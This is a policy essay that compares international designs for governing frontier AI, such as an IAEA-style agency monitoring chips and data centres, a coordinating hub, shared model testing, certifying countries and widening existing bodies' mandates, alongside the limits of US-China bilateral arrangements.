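Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that any single agency could do everything governing AI requires. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that governments must work on several problems at once, such as understanding the science, sharing the benefits and limiting military uses. Separate institutions can have different members, perhaps nearly every country for the science and a small group of capable countries for security. These institutions can also start with voluntary agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

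Klein and Patrick accept that a system with nobody in charge can leave gaps, and that dissatisfied countries can use it to create rival bodies. To address this, they propose that governments agree on shared principles early. Shared principles would do little about risks that arise before a model is used, since a principle that developers should guard their models doesn't give anyone the right to check that they do. But their argument is compatible with a strong agency for frontier models, as long as other institutions handle other problems. The climate regime complex, which they use as a comparison, includes the Montreal Protocol, which has binding limits.

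Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralisation, discusses what the rules should apply to in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Chesterman's summary, Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques because the same technique can do good or harm. Bans on particular harms have worked better in the past, but negotiators have to define the harm. Maas therefore proposes that rules focus on capabilities. This approach suits risks that arise before a model is used, because a model has its capabilities as soon as training ends. But it makes the rules depend on capability tests, which still miss a lot.

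Chesterman's main objection is that institutional design cannot be separated from power. Maas writes constantly about what "we" should do, but the governments and companies that could act have different interests, and some may not want to act. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments committed to making their digital laws respect human rights but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

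Chesterman also thinks that governments usually need a crisis before they create major international institutions. They founded the United Nations after the Second World War, and the IAEA grew out of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sometimes act quickly without a crisis. In mid-2026, Chesterman saw signs that cybersecurity fears after Claude Mythos Preview were beginning to change attitudes to AI.

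No design can work if the people with power refuse it, and whether they refuse depends partly on the design. A government that would never let foreign inspectors into its laboratories might still share test results. The five designs below differ greatly in how much the people with power would have to agree to.

### A central agency like the IAEA

The IAEA controls nuclear material regardless of its stated use. Its inspectors check that none of this material goes missing from civilian sites, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI agency that worked this way could act before a model entered any sector.

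Advanced chips are the closest equivalent of uranium in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would set safety standards for frontier training, monitor the data centres where it happens and help other countries benefit from the technology. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run. Later, inspectors could visit data centres in person.

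The agency would need to know where the chips are, which training runs are planned and how well developers protect the results. It would put pressure on countries mainly through a linked treaty that let them import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Belfield points out that only one to three companies worldwide carry out some steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear work has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

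Belfield argues that training AI is very physical, in reply to critics who say AI is only software and therefore much harder to control than uranium. If the growth in computing continues, by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, enough for a city of a million people. This argument is good for training but weak for what happens afterwards. Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be stolen without anything going missing, because the thief only copies them. The thief also needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it.

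Counting chips also does not show what a model can do. An inspector who finds a hundred thousand chips in use still has to find out whether they are training a model for translation or one for hacking. Belfield acknowledges that the plan becomes less attractive if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power or spread the work over many small sites.

The United States, China and the main chip-making countries would have to join a central AI agency. The nuclear precedent is discouraging because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but the five nuclear powers it recognises let the IAEA into civilian sites only voluntarily. An AI agency would have to start with the countries that already have the technology, which the IAEA was not able to do.

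Access to American chips may not persuade China either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, China has placed few orders for the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy because it is building its own. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips, so access could still be worth something. But in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access, including to chips that Chinese users rent abroad. The US government can't easily offer chips as a reward while restricting them to stay ahead of China.

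An agency without both countries would mostly inspect places where nobody trains frontier models. It could still grow, as the IAEA did after starting around 1960 with research reactors and small power plants. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or even decades to build.

### A hub that connects the sectoral bodies

Governments could instead ask a small office to collect information from ICAO, the WHO, the financial bodies and others, and to look for problems that none of them can see alone. Klein and Patrick note that the UN's advisers on AI mentioned the Financial Stability Board, which does this for finance, as a promising model.

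Such a hub would be good at fixing coordination failures. Its staff could notice that two sectors' backup systems depend on the same AI model, or propose a common deadline for banks, hospitals and phone companies to switch to new cryptography. It would mainly need reports that the sectoral bodies already have or could request. Governments would find it easy to join because they would give up no powers.

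For the same reason, the hub could compel very little. It would know only what its members knew about a frontier model, and no sectoral body has a right to information about a model that a company uses only in-house. Governments would have to renegotiate treaties to let the hub overrule ICAO or the WHO, and they would still have no rule for the developers.

A hub for AI could easily become another annual conference like the UN's Internet Governance Forum. According to Cihon and colleagues, the forum discusses subjects that cut across many institutions but has no mandate even to consolidate those institutions' principles.

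### Shared testing

Bank supervisors want to know whether a new model can break into payment systems, and aviation regulators whether it can break into air traffic control. Few of them can test this themselves. A joint testing centre could examine each frontier model once, under secure conditions, and give each sectoral body the results relevant to its work.

The network of national AI institutes already provides much of the groundwork, although it has no right to see a model. Belfield suggests that when institutes agree on the best way to test for a particular danger and use it in their own countries, they have in effect created an international standard. Developers would benefit too, because they wouldn't have to arrange access differently for each of a dozen governments.

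The testers would need access to models before release to give useful early warning, preferably before the developer starts using them in-house. They would also need versions without the usual filters. Only developers' own governments can now require them to provide this access. The centre could begin with the American and British institutes and still help many other countries, but it would not cover Chinese models until China joined or shared comparable results.

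The results would be dangerous to share. If the centre announced that a model can break into a common banking system, attackers would learn this as well as banks. The centre could tell supervisors to strengthen a certain kind of system without explaining the attack, but some governments would object to receiving only part of the findings. Testing can also cause harm, as AISI's July incident showed, and a centre that tested every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies.

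This design is most likely to fail by giving regulators false reassurance. Tests miss some abilities, and a regulator far from the laboratory may assume that an ability doesn't exist because the tests didn't find it. The design still gives sectoral bodies the early warning they most need without changing their mandates, but it doesn't let anyone stop a release.

### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators meet an agreed standard for AI. Other countries would refuse imports made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Belfield contrasts this with the IAEA approach, in which inspectors would check companies and data centres directly, but sees the two as points on a spectrum.

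Aviation shows how certification can work. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until the regulator restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. This restriction gave Mexico a strong commercial reason to fix its oversight.

Klein and Patrick prefer the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty behind it, but it publishes a list of countries with poor controls, and banks reduce their business there. The IMF and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards, so rules set by a group of rich countries came to apply almost everywhere.

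The certifiers would need to know whether a country's AI regulators do their job, which is less sensitive information than how a model works. Good laws that nobody enforces could still mislead them. They would have to look at some real inspections to avoid this, and companies might object to that almost as much as to an international inspector.

Enforcement would be harder than in aviation, where a regulator can easily tell which country an airline comes from. If most factories and offices use AI, nearly every product will have some AI in its supply chain, and banning such products would stop most trade. A narrower penalty, such as blocking a country's AI services, would be more realistic.

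The main economies would have to take part and be willing to deny the United States or China a certificate if either fell short. I expect the scheme to break down here, because neither country would accept the penalty without retaliating. Klein and Patrick also warn that a rival group such as BRICS might copy the method, so a country denied one certificate could get another. Certification would work best on the next ten countries to host frontier developers, because they would have more to lose.

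### Wider mandates for existing bodies

Governments closed the gap on refrigerants by widening the Montreal Protocol. They could try something similar for AI by giving the WHO power over models that might help someone design a pathogen, and ICAO power over models that might disrupt air traffic. Both agencies already have headquarters and nearly universal membership.

Each body would need access to the model, though, and a developer could face ten inspections requiring much the same evidence. Shared testing could solve this. A more serious weakness is that some risks belong to no sector. Badly guarded model weights endanger both hospitals and banks, and a model that speeds up AI research at its own developer does not become a health or aviation problem until much later. Each body would check for harms in its own sector, so none would check whether the developer could still control the model.

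Governments could give that job to an existing global body, but none knows AI developers as well as the Montreal Protocol's institutions knew refrigerant makers. A telecommunications or economic organisation that started to license frontier models would in effect be a central AI agency, and powerful states would object to it as they would to a new one.

The table shows how far each design could address the five risks if governments agreed to it.

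| Design | Theft of weights | Harm during testing | Internal use | Attack abilities across sectors | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agency | Could inspect security, but not recover a copy | Could require isolation and live monitoring | Could monitor large training runs and data centres | Could warn defenders | Could require tests first |
| Hub | Almost nothing | Could spread lessons from known incidents | Almost nothing | Could pass on warnings and align deadlines | Could pass on warnings |
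| Shared testing | Nothing, and adds a target | Could spread safer methods, but also runs risky tests | Could assess the model, if given access | The most useful design for early warning | Could inform the decision |
| Certifying countries | Could require a national security law | Could require national rules on tests | Could require national inspections | Could require national testing and warnings | Could require a national licence |
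| Wider mandates | Little, unless one body takes charge | Only tests that threaten a sector | Little | Good within each sector | Separate objections from each body |

### Could the United States and China handle it themselves?

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. A single American law could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and a Chinese law could cover most of the others. National regulators can enforce rules through courts and police, and they can enter a company's offices without a treaty. An international inspector would need the host government's permission, and a government willing to give it could send its own inspectors sooner.

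I think this is the best argument against a central agency. It applies even to internal deployment, where international bodies have the least power. But it depends on what the two governments actually do.

The US federal government still relies mostly on companies' promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as continuing self-regulation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according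 to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). These auditors may find real problems, but the accord does not legally require a company to fix them.

Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

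The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to covering risks before use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. None of the five international designs normally goes that far.

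But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Congress has also tended to move slowly on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

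The talks with China are at an earlier stage. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a round of their AI dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the governments would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

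That could be useful, since each side might learn how to detect a dangerous ability without revealing its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Klein and Patrick compare such measures to the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helped the two sides avoid misunderstandings but did not limit their weapons.

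In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in major military decisions. Such an agreement is useful, but it concerns military uses of AI and would not apply to a company's test or internal deployment. The disputes over chips and export controls also continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

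### What two governments would still miss

Open weights are a good test of a two-country approach. If both governments required a licence before a company published a frontier model's weights, they could stop most dangerous releases. If only one did, people everywhere could still download the other country's models, and the stricter country would have hurt its own companies for little benefit. Even a joint rule would become less effective over time, as developers elsewhere learned to build models that once only the leaders could make. It might delay the spread of dangerous models by a year or two, which could be very valuable if defenders used the time.

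National law can do a lot to prevent the theft of model weights, because a government can order a developer to improve its security. It can do much less once a thief has taken the weights to another country, where police would have to investigate and cloud companies would have to refuse to run the model. Wider cooperation would help, though it could come from a network of police forces and cloud regulators instead of an AI agency.

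The United States and China may also want to steal model weights from each other. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Within about three years, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A similar promise about model weights would be hard to trust, and each government might prefer to spend money on better security instead.

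The remaining countries have the most to lose from a purely bilateral arrangement. A bank in Nairobi can suffer from an attack by an American model, but Kenyans don't vote in American elections, and an American regulator would put American losses first. Even a careful regulator might delay warning foreign hospitals, just as other governments had to wait for news of the cryptographic weaknesses.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. Belfield's agency would offer a similar exchange, giving countries that follow the safety rules access to AI and help in using it.

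Klein and Patrick doubt that this bargain would work well for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so countries that wanted nuclear power had to accept strict conditions. If Western governments attach strict conditions to AI today, a country can turn to China. WAICO makes that easier, since its published plans include training and suppliers but no inspections.

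Countries without a frontier developer still have some influence. The Netherlands makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and the EU can close a large market to a developer that ignores its rules. Most African and Latin American countries have much less to bargain with. They might do better to ask for something small and specific, such as a right to be warned when tests show that a model can attack systems they depend on. The United States and China could grant that right without letting foreign inspectors into their laboratories, but a country that received no warning could not tell whether there had been anything to report.
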